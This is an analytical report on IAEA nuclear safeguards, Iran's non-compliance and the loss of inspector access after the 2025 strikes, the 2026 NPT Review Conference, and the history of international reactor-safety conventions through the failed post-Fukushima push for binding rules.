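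Environmental samples make these visits more useful. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles too small to see. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a building that supposedly handles only reactor fuel needs explaining, but particles can arrive on second-hand equipment. Iran blamed some of its early traces on centrifuge parts from Pakistan, and the agency found that this largely fitted the evidence.

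The protocol was a compromise with industry, as INFCIRC/153 had been. The agency's staff had wanted states to report both imports and exports, and wanted to check those reports. States accepted regular reports of exports only, without systematic checks, and kept goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses off the lists.

A state can also decline the protocol. By March 2009, 85 non-nuclear-weapon states had adopted it. Only six treaty members with more than one nuclear facility had not: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. By the mid-2020s the total had risen to around 140 states, including Mexico. Without a protocol, the agency normally draws conclusions only about declared material. Because the United Arab Emirates has a protocol in force, the agency could assure its neighbours that it had no undeclared material.

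All five nuclear-weapon states have protocols too, and Rosenthal and colleagues think the other states would not have approved the text if the five had been unwilling to take part. The United States accepted all the measures in the text. China and Russia accepted only those that concern their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes with Western governments. Its 1974 safeguards agreement stayed in force throughout.

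From 2018 the agency investigated uranium traces at places Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that Iran's failure to explain them was non-compliance, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined on 22 June, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

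Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, so Iran would have needed only a little more enrichment.

The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it says is the agency's report of 13 November 2026. The text, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), gives the sequence of events after the strikes. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, and Grossi answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled the Cairo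 agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on the country.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. By late November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September. The agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The wording is close to paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, which allows such a finding to be reported to the Security Council. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

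Grossi said on 18 November that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the 60 per cent uranium for about 18 months. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure the material again. The agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site. Some of the rest may be under rubble, and it will be hard to prove that none has gone elsewhere.

Iran, China and Russia want a full end to hostilities and credible guarantees against new attacks before inspections resume, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors' return. Iran's argument is reasonable for the bombed buildings, which may be dangerous to enter, but much weaker for paperwork. Iran could report what uranium it still has and tell the agency where the Isfahan plant is without letting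 anyone into a damaged tunnel.

### The route to the Security Council

Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it has no deadline for doing so. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three occasions on which the Board put off reporting Iran after its finding of June 2025. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

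The Board had reported several governments to the Council before. Romania and Libya had come forward themselves, so the Council had little to do, but the other cases were harder.

| State | Year of report | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Had already ordered inspectors in after the Gulf War |
| North Korea | 1993 | Called on it to comply, without imposing sanctions |
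| North Korea | 2003 | Imposed sanctions only after the bomb test of 2006 |
| Iran | 2006 | Demanded a halt to some nuclear work, then imposed several rounds of sanctions |
| Syria | 2011 | Took no action |
| Iran | 2026 | Heard Grossi's appeal for access in October |

The Council did most about Iran between 2006 and 2010, when all five permanent members were willing to impose sanctions. Those sanctions probably helped bring about the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection, although American and European measures against its oil and banks put more pressure on its economy. The Council suspended its sanctions under the deal, and they returned in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), new action is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it, and both condemned the IAEA's referral as lacking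 a legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

The referral put the breach on the Council's agenda, and it gives governments a legal argument for imposing their own sanctions. But whether a state is punished for breaking its safeguards agreement depends more on its relations with the Council's five permanent members than on the breach itself.

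### The 2026 Review Conference

The members of the NPT review the treaty about every five years and adopt their conclusions by consensus. Their conference in New York in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told reporters that a very important reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on mentioning Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

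The text on safeguards had already been weakened during drafting. The first draft dealt at length with the finding against Iran and its undeclared material, and the last had a single paragraph in brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) noted that the third revision also dropped a reference to cooperation over "undeclared nuclear material". The president removed a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. The European Union's representative said afterwards that the safeguards language could have been stronger.

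The conference's failure to reach consensus did not weaken any state's legal duty, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Agreement would not have strengthened that duty much either, since the conference cannot impose the Additional Protocol on any state. But if the members cannot agree on how to describe a finding of non-compliance, they are unlikely to agree on tighter rules. Their next conference is in 2031.

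### What the duty leaves out

Even if every member complied fully, safeguards would leave out much of the world's nuclear material, including the weapons material of the five nuclear-weapon states. In India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, the agency inspects only particular plants.

No state has yet used paragraph 14 to take material out of safeguards for naval reactors. Australia may be among the first, because under the AUKUS partnership of 2021 the United States and Britain are to provide it with submarines that run on weapons-grade uranium. Brazil is developing a nuclear submarine and enriches its own uranium. Both countries have opened talks with the agency on how to apply the paragraph.

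Inspectors cannot count fuel inside a submarine on patrol, and navies will not want them to study the reactor. A government planning a bomb could claim to be building submarines. Australia says that its fuel will arrive in sealed units and that it will not enrich or reprocess uranium, which would make diversion difficult. A country that makes its own naval fuel would be harder to check, because it could move uranium out of the accounts before putting it into a reactor.

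The last gap is that withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally ends a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement. The required three months' notice gives other governments some time, but a state that already had separated plutonium could make weapon parts within weeks. The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was legally valid, and some still do not accept that it was.

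### Late detection and early warning

Critics such as Cochran argue that inspectors would often detect a diversion too late, and the size of measurement errors at large plants supports them. Past cases also support them, but for a different reason. To detect Iraq's secret programme, the agency needed access to buildings beyond the plants it inspected and information from other governments. More exact accounting would not have caught the programme, because it did not depend on hiding a few kilograms within the measurement error of an inspected plant.

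Rosenthal and colleagues defend the older system, writing that there have been no significant diversions of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement and crediting the strength of the checks on declared stocks. Their claim is hard to test, because a successful diversion might never have been detected, and they wrote before the agency lost track of Iran's uranium. Still, Iraq spent years and a great deal of money on secret enrichment even though its research reactor fuel contained highly enriched uranium. Inspection of that fuel is a likely reason. A government that has to build a second, hidden industry needs more time and gives foreign intelligence services more to notice.

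But deterrence has limits. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its inspected fuel and make a bomb. Once Iraq expected a war anyway, the risk that inspectors would report the programme mattered much less. The bombing of January 1991 interrupted the work.

South Africa is better evidence that inspection can expose past violations, at least where a government cooperates. It joined the treaty in 1991 without mentioning that it had built nuclear weapons. The government let inspectors go wherever they asked, and they investigated a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert that lay under a concrete pad used for repairing vehicles. Their questions about the shaft and about discrepancies in the uranium accounts helped lead South Africa to disclose the programme in 1993.

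Safeguards cannot guarantee a warning before a state has a bomb, especially if it has already stockpiled plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a state still has to build its plants, inspectors can give years of warning, as they did in North Korea. In Iran they recorded the growth of the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent until the month of the strikes. Iran's government now complains that facilities it had opened to inspection were attacked, and that it is being asked for precise information about what remains. Other governments may see the same risk in inspection, which would give them a reason to declare less.

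## How safety came to rest on national responsibility

In 1974, when the IAEA began its main programme of reactor safety standards, utilities were ordering 25 to 35 nuclear power plants a year. Many would be the first in their country, and governments were asking the agency to judge whether the plants were safe. According to Fischer, the agency could either keep a standing team of experts to examine each project, or get governments to agree on technical principles and let them examine the projects themselves. It chose the second, and planned five codes and 47 guides.

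Hibbs writes that the agency's staff tried to make their safety standards legally binding as early as the 1960s, but that the Board has never agreed. The Board chose recommendations in 1974 and did so again in the 1980s, when the series of codes was complete. Although the codes were only advisory, some Western European experts thought the programme was a disguised attempt to impose American standards on the French and German nuclear industries, a fear that Fischer calls unfounded. Safeguards had gone ahead despite similar fears because the superpowers wanted them, but no comparably powerful government seems to have pressed for binding safety rules.

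Hibbs gives two reasons for the resistance. A binding minimum would be hard to raise later, and a regulator above the state might blur the principle that the state is responsible for its own reactors. Many governments followed the codes anyway. Hungary based its safety rules of the late 1970s on them. In replies to a questionnaire in 1987, 47 states indicated that their regulators generally conformed to the agency's recommendations, though nobody checked their answers. Hans Blix, the Director General, later said that the practical difference between well-developed recommendations and a binding treaty was "perhaps not very great", although governments felt more committed to a treaty.

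### Three Mile Island and the invited missions

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. It was the first major accident at a civil nuclear power station, though it injured nobody and released little radiation. Customers worldwide cancelled 14 plants that year and ordered eight.

Sigvard Eklund, Blix's predecessor, called together leading safety experts. They recommended, among other things, that states should ask the agency to check their safety work routinely. Eklund proposed two treaties, one on reporting accidents promptly and the other on helping countries after an accident. The Board turned both down, saying clear guidelines would be enough. It welcomed a larger safety programme, provided voluntary contributions paid for it in the first year, but was wary of adding permanent staff. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain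 stressed that national authorities were ultimately responsible for safety.

This left the agency with safety reviews that governments invited. In 1982 it created Operational Safety Review Teams, and the first went to South Korea the following year. A team usually has five or six experts from various countries and two or three agency staff. They spend about three weeks at a power station, studying its management, operation, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency planning, and send the government their findings. They do not assess the plant's overall safety or compare it with others. If an agency mission finds glaring deficiencies, the agency writes to the government and strongly urges it to correct them.

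Although the missions were voluntary, by the end of 1995 teams had reviewed 69 plants in 28 countries, and Belgium, India and Kazakhstan were the only member states with power reactors that had never received a mission. But the missions spread mostly after 1986, when the much worse accident at Chernobyl led industrial countries to invite teams too.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions of 1986

During a test on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine switched off important safety systems and withdrew most of the control rods, which slow the chain reaction. When the power surged, they dropped the rods back in. Because of a flaw in the rods' design, this probably made the surge worse, and the reactor exploded.

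The Soviet authorities had known about the weaknesses of this type of reactor. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl unit in 1982 had pointed to them, and engineers had discovered the flaw in the rods at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. Fischer reports that the authorities, who were responsible for the reactor, did little or nothing in response. This is the strongest argument against leaving safety to the state. The agency's review missions would not have helped much even if the Soviet Union had invited them, because they examined how staff ran a plant, and the worst faults were in the design.

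The rest of the world learned of the accident two days after it happened. In May and June the Board agreed to the drafting of the two treaties it had refused Eklund. Experts from member states wrote the texts in July and August, and a special session of the General Conference approved them in September, five months after the explosion.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must at once tell the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected what has happened, when and where. It must then promptly share the information it has that would help others limit the harm, such as the probable cause, the size and make-up of the release,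 the weather, and the measures it is taking to protect people. The treaty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, and the transport and use of radioactive materials. Reporting other accidents, such as those with nuclear weapons, is voluntary. The treaty sets no radiation level above which a release counts as significant, so the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it must report.

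The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency mainly requires states to respond to requests for help, which they are free to refuse. A country that needs help may ask any other party, directly or through the agency, whether or not the accident began on its own territory. The other party must promptly decide whether it can help and say on what terms. Parties must also tell the agency, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available. The country that receives help directs it on its own territory and may have to pay for it. Brazil made the first request in 1987, after people broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine in Goiânia.

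Governments agreed on these duties quickly, in part because much of the preparation was already done. After Three Mile Island, the secretariat and national experts had drawn up recommendations on both subjects, and Blix said in 1994 that such agreed principles had made the drafting much easier. Chernobyl also weakened the Soviet Union, the government most likely to object. In Hibbs's view, the accident was so large that it deprived Moscow of political leverage.

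The content of the duties probably mattered most, since neither treaty requires a government to change a reactor, spend much money before an accident or let a foreigner look inside a plant. Every country could imagine being downwind of an accident, and a telephone call cost little. The special session that adopted the treaties also declared that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities. A treaty about how to build and run reactors would have interfered with that responsibility, and governments took another eight years to agree on one.

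### Standards or principles

Klaus Töpfer, Germany's environment minister, proposed such a treaty in 1991 at an IAEA conference that European Community member states had requested. The conference's findings already favoured national enforcement. The agency then convened a group of legal and technical experts under Zygmund Domaratzki of Canada. More than 120 people from 53 countries took part in its seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994.

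The main dispute was whether the treaty should contain detailed technical standards or only general principles. For *Nuclear Safety* (1993), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, interviewed representatives of 24 countries, 18 of which ran 87 per cent of the world's nuclear power plants. Twenty-one of the 24, including the United States, wanted general principles and opposed an international enforcer. The other three had no nuclear power plants but had neighbours that did. They wanted binding standards and an international body to oversee them, and two also wanted compulsory inspections, possibly by the IAEA.

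American officials argued that standards could infringe national sovereignty, that turning them into binding law would be slow and complicated, and that reactors differed too much for one detailed set of rules. They also feared that a treaty would reflect the "lowest common denominator", with weaker obligations than many countries already imposed. Officials from two of the three dissenting countries replied that Western plants already exceeded the international standards, and that the standards were needed to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum.

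The dissenters had the stronger argument about the lowest common denominator, since an international minimum would not have stopped the United States from keeping stricter rules. The variety of reactor designs was a more serious difficulty. But some countries that opposed binding standards were willing to use standards as a yardstick when governments reviewed one another's reports. The United States opposed that too, saying that experience of running reactors mattered more in a review than standards did. Using standards this way would have created no new legal duty, so the United States evidently objected to outside measurement as well as to binding law. But the American representative also wanted a mandatory process that would put pressure on countries with weak safety programmes.

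These were mainly countries with Soviet-designed reactors. Many of the older plants had no emergency cooling for the core and no structure to contain a release. Many were also in countries without an effective regulator. A State Department official told GAO that the treaty was kept mild largely so that the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe would accept it. American officials thought these countries would not sign a strict treaty they could not comply with.

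Their reasoning was sound but limited. A government with no weapons programme can meet its safeguards duties by keeping honest accounts of its nuclear material and admitting inspectors, but to meet strict reactor standards it might have to rebuild or close plants that supplied much of its electricity. A penalty would not have given Ukraine the money to improve its reactors. In 1994 it said that it intended to improve them but would not have the money until its economy had stabilised.

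Senior IAEA safety officials saw the drawbacks of this approach. The director of the agency's nuclear safety division told GAO that opponents of nuclear power could easily dismiss the convention as weak and lacking in substance. His deputy thought it was technically flawed unless it dealt with the reactors known to be deficient. GAO noted that the draft offered no measurable way to tell whether a country's reactors were becoming safer.

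### The conference of June 1994

Delegations from 83 states met in Vienna for four days in June 1994 to adopt a nuclear safety treaty. In his opening remarks, printed with the treaty in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), Director General Hans Blix said that safety had long been mainly a national concern, while the commitment to peaceful use had been "an intensely international concern" since before the agency existed.

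Austria said it would have preferred mandatory minimum standards and a regulatory role for the agency like its role in safeguards, but it accepted the draft as the best compromise available. Brazil wanted the parties to encourage safety "without mandatory or punitive measures". Romania, which was building its first plant, thought it unacceptable to treat safety as an exclusively national matter, but it praised the mild approach because more countries would join.

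Iraq made the most far-reaching proposals. It wanted a right to inspect power plants to verify that they met the treaty's safety requirements, and measures against any state that failed to shut down a plant when it should. Iraq was then under intrusive UN inspection and had no power reactors, so the proposals would have placed no new burden on it. The conference adopted neither. The Swiss delegate expressed the prevailing mood when he said he preferred an imperfect convention to none.

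### What the convention requires

The preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. It calls the treaty an "incentive Convention" and commits the parties to apply fundamental safety principles rather than detailed safety standards. It mentions international guidelines on how to reach a high level of safety but doesn't oblige anyone to follow them. The principles come largely from an IAEA document that experts had already agreed on.

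The treaty covers only civil power plants on land and the fuel and waste facilities on the same site, so it leaves out military reactors, research reactors and separate reprocessing plants. Of the 24 governments that GAO interviewed, 16 had wanted a wider scope, most often to include radioactive waste. They settled for a promise in the preamble to start work on a separate waste treaty.

Each party must have safety regulations, a licensing system that forbids running a plant without a licence, and inspectors who can enforce the terms. It must give its regulator enough authority, money and skilled staff, and keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The licence holder has prime responsibility for the plant's safety. These articles would have required a real change in the Soviet Union, where responsibility for nuclear safety had been unclear.

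For existing plants, the state must review safety as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it cannot make a plant safe enough, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. It may consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects when setting the date. Turkey, which had no power reactors but had neighbours that did, wanted an immediate shutdown whatever the economic consequences. Ukraine wanted the opposite change, so that the timing "shall" reflect the energy situation, but the conference kept "may".

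Before it builds a plant, a state must evaluate the site and the plant's likely effect on people and the environment. It must consult neighbouring parties that an accident might affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to make their own assessment, but they cannot veto the plant. The design must provide several reliable layers of protection against a release of radioactive material, known as defence in depth, and must use technology proven by experience, testing or analysis. The treaty sets no minimum number of layers and no limit on the probability of a meltdown.

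The radiation article also lets each government set the limits. Exposure must be as low as reasonably achievable, and nobody may receive more than the "prescribed national dose limits". The Turkish delegate found this disappointing. Most of the technical articles oblige a state to take "the appropriate steps", and the state decides what is appropriate.

### How a national report goes through a review meeting

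The convention relies on governments to question one another. Each party must report on how it has carried out every obligation and attend a review meeting at least every three years. The IAEA, as secretariat, organises the meetings and passes on the documents but does not judge the reports.

A country with two ageing reactors that reported to the April 2008 meeting would have begun by assessing itself. The conference had attached non-binding guidance on reports to its final record. During the drafting, the United States, India and three other countries had proposed that a state unable to demonstrate that it had met an obligation should say in its report what it was doing about it. Under the final version, a state should do so when its report "states that a particular obligation has not been met". A government that believed its old reactors were adequate would therefore have had no shortfall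 to explain.

The other parties would then have read the report and sent written questions, perhaps about the reactors' emergency cooling or the regulator's budget, and the government would have replied in writing. In Vienna it would have presented its report to one of six country groups. Each group mixed countries with nuclear programmes of different sizes and some with no reactors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. In 2008 the groups met for five and a half days, and with 55 parties divided among them, each country had a little over half a day on average. Under the safeguards rules, by contrast, inspectors may spend up to 50 days a year at a single reactor.

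In that half-day, foreign regulators could have pressed the government on its answers. They could have pointed out that a neighbour had already fitted better cooling to the same type of reactor, or asked when the regulator would get more staff. They could not have visited the plant or demanded its records. The group would have noted good practices, remaining challenges and planned improvements. The convention would have kept the delegates' debate confidential. The public document that closes each meeting needs consensus, so the government could have resisted any wording that singled it out.

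The strongest pressure comes at the next meeting, when the other parties can ask whether the government did what it had promised. At the second meeting, in 2002, the parties noticed that some reports did not clearly identify what had changed since the first meeting, so some groups spent longer on them. By their own assessment, the parties had also made progress on the independence and funding of regulators and on improvements to older plants. Western governments and banks were also paying for work on Soviet-designed reactors in those years, so it is uncertain how much of the progress was due to the convention.

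The agency's invited missions had clearer effects at the same plants. From 1989 to mid-1995 it sent 99 engineering review missions to 24 countries, and about two-thirds of the missions examined earthquake risks in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. These missions found that the buildings around reactors and emergency generators were ordinary industrial structures with little bracing against earthquakes. Bulgaria, Slovakia, Hungary and Armenia then decided to strengthen theirs. By examining the buildings, the missions found a specific fault that a government might have left out of a report on its own performance.

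### The convention on the four counts

The convention is as legally binding as any safeguards agreement. It came into force in October 1996, and NTI counts 95 states that have ratified it, besides Euratom. When India joined in 2005, every country with an operating power reactor was a party. The mild text had achieved the wide membership the Americans wanted, including the countries with Soviet-designed reactors.

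The treaty does less well at setting a specific standard. Outsiders can tell whether a country has a licensing law, whether the ministry that promotes nuclear power also controls the regulator, and whether anyone has tested the emergency plans. But they can't tell from the treaty whether a particular reactor is safe enough to run, because that depends on what is appropriate or reasonably practicable.

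The treaty allows limited outside checking. The other parties have a standing right to read a country's report and question it, whereas the agency's review missions need an invitation each time. But the parties see only what the government has chosen to write. They have also met less often than the treaty requires. It allows three years between meetings, but six passed between the seventh, in 2017, and the combined eighth and ninth, held in March 2023 after the pandemic.

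Countries face hardly any consequence for failing to comply with the treaty. Parties that disagree about it must consult at one of their meetings, and it provides no other way to settle the dispute. The notification convention of 1986 is stronger, since it lets a dispute go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice unless a state has opted out. Bangladesh, Lebanon, Mali, Moldova, Singapore and Sri Lanka neither submitted a report for the treaty's 2002 review meeting nor attended it, and Portugal submitted a report but did not attend. The meeting recorded this but imposed no penalty. None of the seven had a power reactor, so the lapse endangered nobody, but the treaty gives the parties no stronger response to a country that has one.

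Governments can also stay out of the convention, as Iran did when it started its Bushehr power plant in 2011. The plant stands in an earthquake zone and is closer to five Arab capitals on the Gulf than to Tehran. The IAEA's inspectors could check its fuel under Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement. In June 2013 the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia asked Iran at the Board for reassurance about the plant's safety and urged it to join the convention. They had no right to see how the plant would withstand an earthquake, and Iran's membership would have given them only the chance to read its report and ask questions about it.

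## Why the push for binding safety rules failed after Fukushima

In 2010 Japan told the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) that it "has ensured implementation of the CNS". On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power and cooling at its Fukushima Daiichi power station. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. On 4 April, just over three weeks after the accident, the parties met in Vienna to review one another's reports.

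Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, concludes that Japan had probably not been meeting its obligations under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and points to Article 8, which requires an independent regulator, and Article 17, on the siting of plants. He adds that the convention covered all the general factors behind the disaster but had no means of making a state comply. Japan's government had misjudged its own compliance even though the country was rich and had decades of experience with nuclear power.

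Outside reviews had not prevented the accident either. An IAEA team had reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, said in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin to Push Nuke Rules at G8* (2011) that the agency and others had reviewed the Fukushima site several times, yet its emergency plan was "completely inadequate". Compulsory reviews would therefore not have been enough. Reviewers also needed a firm standard for judging plants and a way to get governments to act on their findings.

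### The Russian, Swiss and IAEA proposals

Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, announced the proposals on 26 April 2011, the 25th anniversary of Chernobyl. S.V. Kirienko, the head of the state nuclear company Rosatom, presented them in June to an IAEA conference of ministers in Vienna. He asked for an amendment obliging countries with nuclear power to keep safety at or above the level of the IAEA's standards (Kirienko, 2011, *Statement by the Director-General, State Atomic Energy Corporation "Rosatom", S.V.Kirienko*). He also wanted the 1986 notification convention to specify what a government must report after an accident, and by when.

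Some critics doubted Russia's motives. Vladimir Chuprov of Greenpeace Russia told The Moscow Times that the plan looked like public relations to calm anti-nuclear feeling. Russia also had reactors to sell. Kirienko's speech advertised its newest designs, which included a device for catching a molten core, and stricter rules could have helped sell such features.

Switzerland went further in early June, when its energy minister, Doris Leuthard, called for binding international standards, with independent inspectors from other countries to check compliance and easy public access to the results, according to *Switzerland demands a strengthening of international safety monitoring*, from the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI. Leuthard argued that a government confident in its regulator had no reason to fear a compulsory review. "Why don't we accept that it is mandatory?" she asked, in Swissinfo's *Energy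 minister explains nuclear exit to G20* (2011). Her government was planning to close all its reactors by 2034, so the new rules would have applied to them for less time than to most other countries' reactors.

Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, made the most practical proposal. In his speech to the ministers, which the IAEA published, he said the agency could not review all 440 of the world's reactors within a few years. He suggested reviewing one plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years. Every operator would have a reason to improve because any plant might be chosen. The agency would share the reports with all member states and send follow-up missions to check whether operators had acted on them.

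Amano's proposal would not have required a treaty change, because governments would have consented in advance to reviews of all their plants, as states under comprehensive safeguards do to inspection. It offered the outside check that reactor safety lacked, but a limited one. If the agency counted by reactor, it would have reviewed about 15 a year, or each reactor about once in thirty years. That was still roughly three times the pace of the invited missions up to 1995.

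Neither Kirienko nor Amano mentioned a penalty. Russia wanted to bind states to a standard, Amano wanted regular outside checks, and Switzerland wanted both.

The agency's own account of the conference, IAEA (2011), records "broad support" for Amano's ideas and says many delegates wanted them at the core of a plan of action. But as the conference began, Swissinfo's *Swiss back binding global nuclear safety rules* reported that most countries preferred voluntary measures. Ministers could welcome regular reviews without agreeing to mandatory ones. Lysenko (2011), in *Is the Nuclear Renaissance Over*, a Russian account of the conference, adds that Argentina and Brazil feared that the countries with the key technologies would impose particular designs or rigid standards on others.

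### How the Action Plan became voluntary

The ministers asked Amano to write the plan by September. His staff sent member states at least three drafts that summer, and diplomats commented on each before the next was sent. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compared the drafts. The agency first dropped the random selection and the target of reviewing a tenth of the world's reactors. The next draft still said that countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but in the draft of 29 August they were "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them. The agency also added the word "voluntarily" to the earlier draft's statement that each country with nuclear power would host at least one operational safety mission within three years.

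The Board approved the plan by consensus on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it nine days later, but states continued to disagree in their statements. Dahl reported for Reuters that Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were disappointed, while the United States, India, China and Pakistan had resisted any move towards compulsory inspection. Canada called the plan a "timid response". The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, called it a "sound beginning" and said that states should first finish assessing their own plants.

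A diplomat quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) also named Russia and Argentina among the chief opponents of giving the IAEA more authority. Russia's position was less contradictory than it looks, because a state can support a duty to meet IAEA standards and still want its own regulator to decide whether it has met them. The convention already worked that way, though its principles were vaguer than the standards.

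Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved* reports that diplomats blamed the changes mainly on American pressure. Time also helped the opponents. Less than six months after the accident, one Western diplomat told Reuters that people were less willing to act together "as thoughts of Fukushima fade slightly".

The voluntary plan encouraged every country with nuclear power plants to host an operational safety mission by 2014. But in May 2013, Amano said that requests for these missions did not appear to have increased since Fukushima (Dalton, 2013, *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*). Several countries had still never asked for one.

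### The Swiss amendment

Supporters of binding rules turned next to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. At an extraordinary meeting in August 2012, the parties discussed draft amendments from Switzerland and Russia and passed them to a working group. They agreed by consensus to revise the guidance on reports and review meetings. The IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012) also states, in a sentence that mattered later, that plants "should" be designed, built and operated to prevent accidents and, if one occurs, to limit its effects and avoid contamination outside the site. It says regulators should apply these objectives to existing plants as well.

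Switzerland's formal proposal of December 2013 was close to that sentence, with "shall" in place of "should". It would have added a paragraph to Article 18, on design and construction. Under its first sentence, power plants "shall be designed and constructed with the objectives of preventing accidents" and, if one happened, mitigating its effects and avoiding "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". Under the second, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out appropriate improvements.

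The proposed text contained no inspections, penalties or numerical limits, and each government would still have judged which improvements were "appropriate". It would have set a somewhat more specific standard, because outsiders could have asked whether a plant's design would keep long-lasting contamination inside the site. Switzerland had also wanted to stop construction of any more "Generation II" reactors, which make up most of the world's existing fleet. That idea was dropped in early discussions because the term was ambiguous, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*.

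Supporters argued that fallout crosses borders, so every country has an interest in how the others build and run their plants. They thought international benchmarks suited a treaty that already required its parties to maintain a high level of safety. Some also hoped to show that the convention could force tangible improvements. The European Union's governments, which had tightened their own common rules in July 2014, backed the proposal.

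### What the opponents said

The objections to outside control that had defeated the proposals of 2011 were raised again against the amendment. American officials believed that domestic regulators should have full control of nuclear safety, and Hibbs writes that China, India and the United States saw compulsory reviews and standards as an incursion into their sovereignty. This argument was weaker against Amano's plan than it sounded, because governments would have lost the right to refuse a review, but the reviewers could only have made recommendations.

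Five of the six states named as leading opponents in 2011 (the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons and have never had to accept inspection of all their civil nuclear material. Argentina, the sixth, is the exception. Canada, Germany and Switzerland, which wanted compulsory reviews, had hosted IAEA inspectors for decades. Being used to inspectors may have made compulsory reviews less alarming, but it cannot fully explain the split, since France also has nuclear weapons and wanted stricter rules.

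Cost was the more serious objection to the amendment. Countries with older reactors, led by the United States, had few objections to the rule for new plants. But they argued that modern safety features would be prohibitively expensive, and sometimes impossible, to install in existing plants, and that those plants would therefore have to close. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

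Hibbs traces this dispute to differences between European and American regulation. European regulators had for years made owners continually upgrade their plants, which owners could afford because they sold electricity in regulated, monopolistic markets. American owners faced more competition, and their regulator required fewer design changes and relied more on cheaper measures that it considered effective. By some industry estimates, French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. But European nuclear companies also worried that their governments would ignore the differences between old and new reactors.

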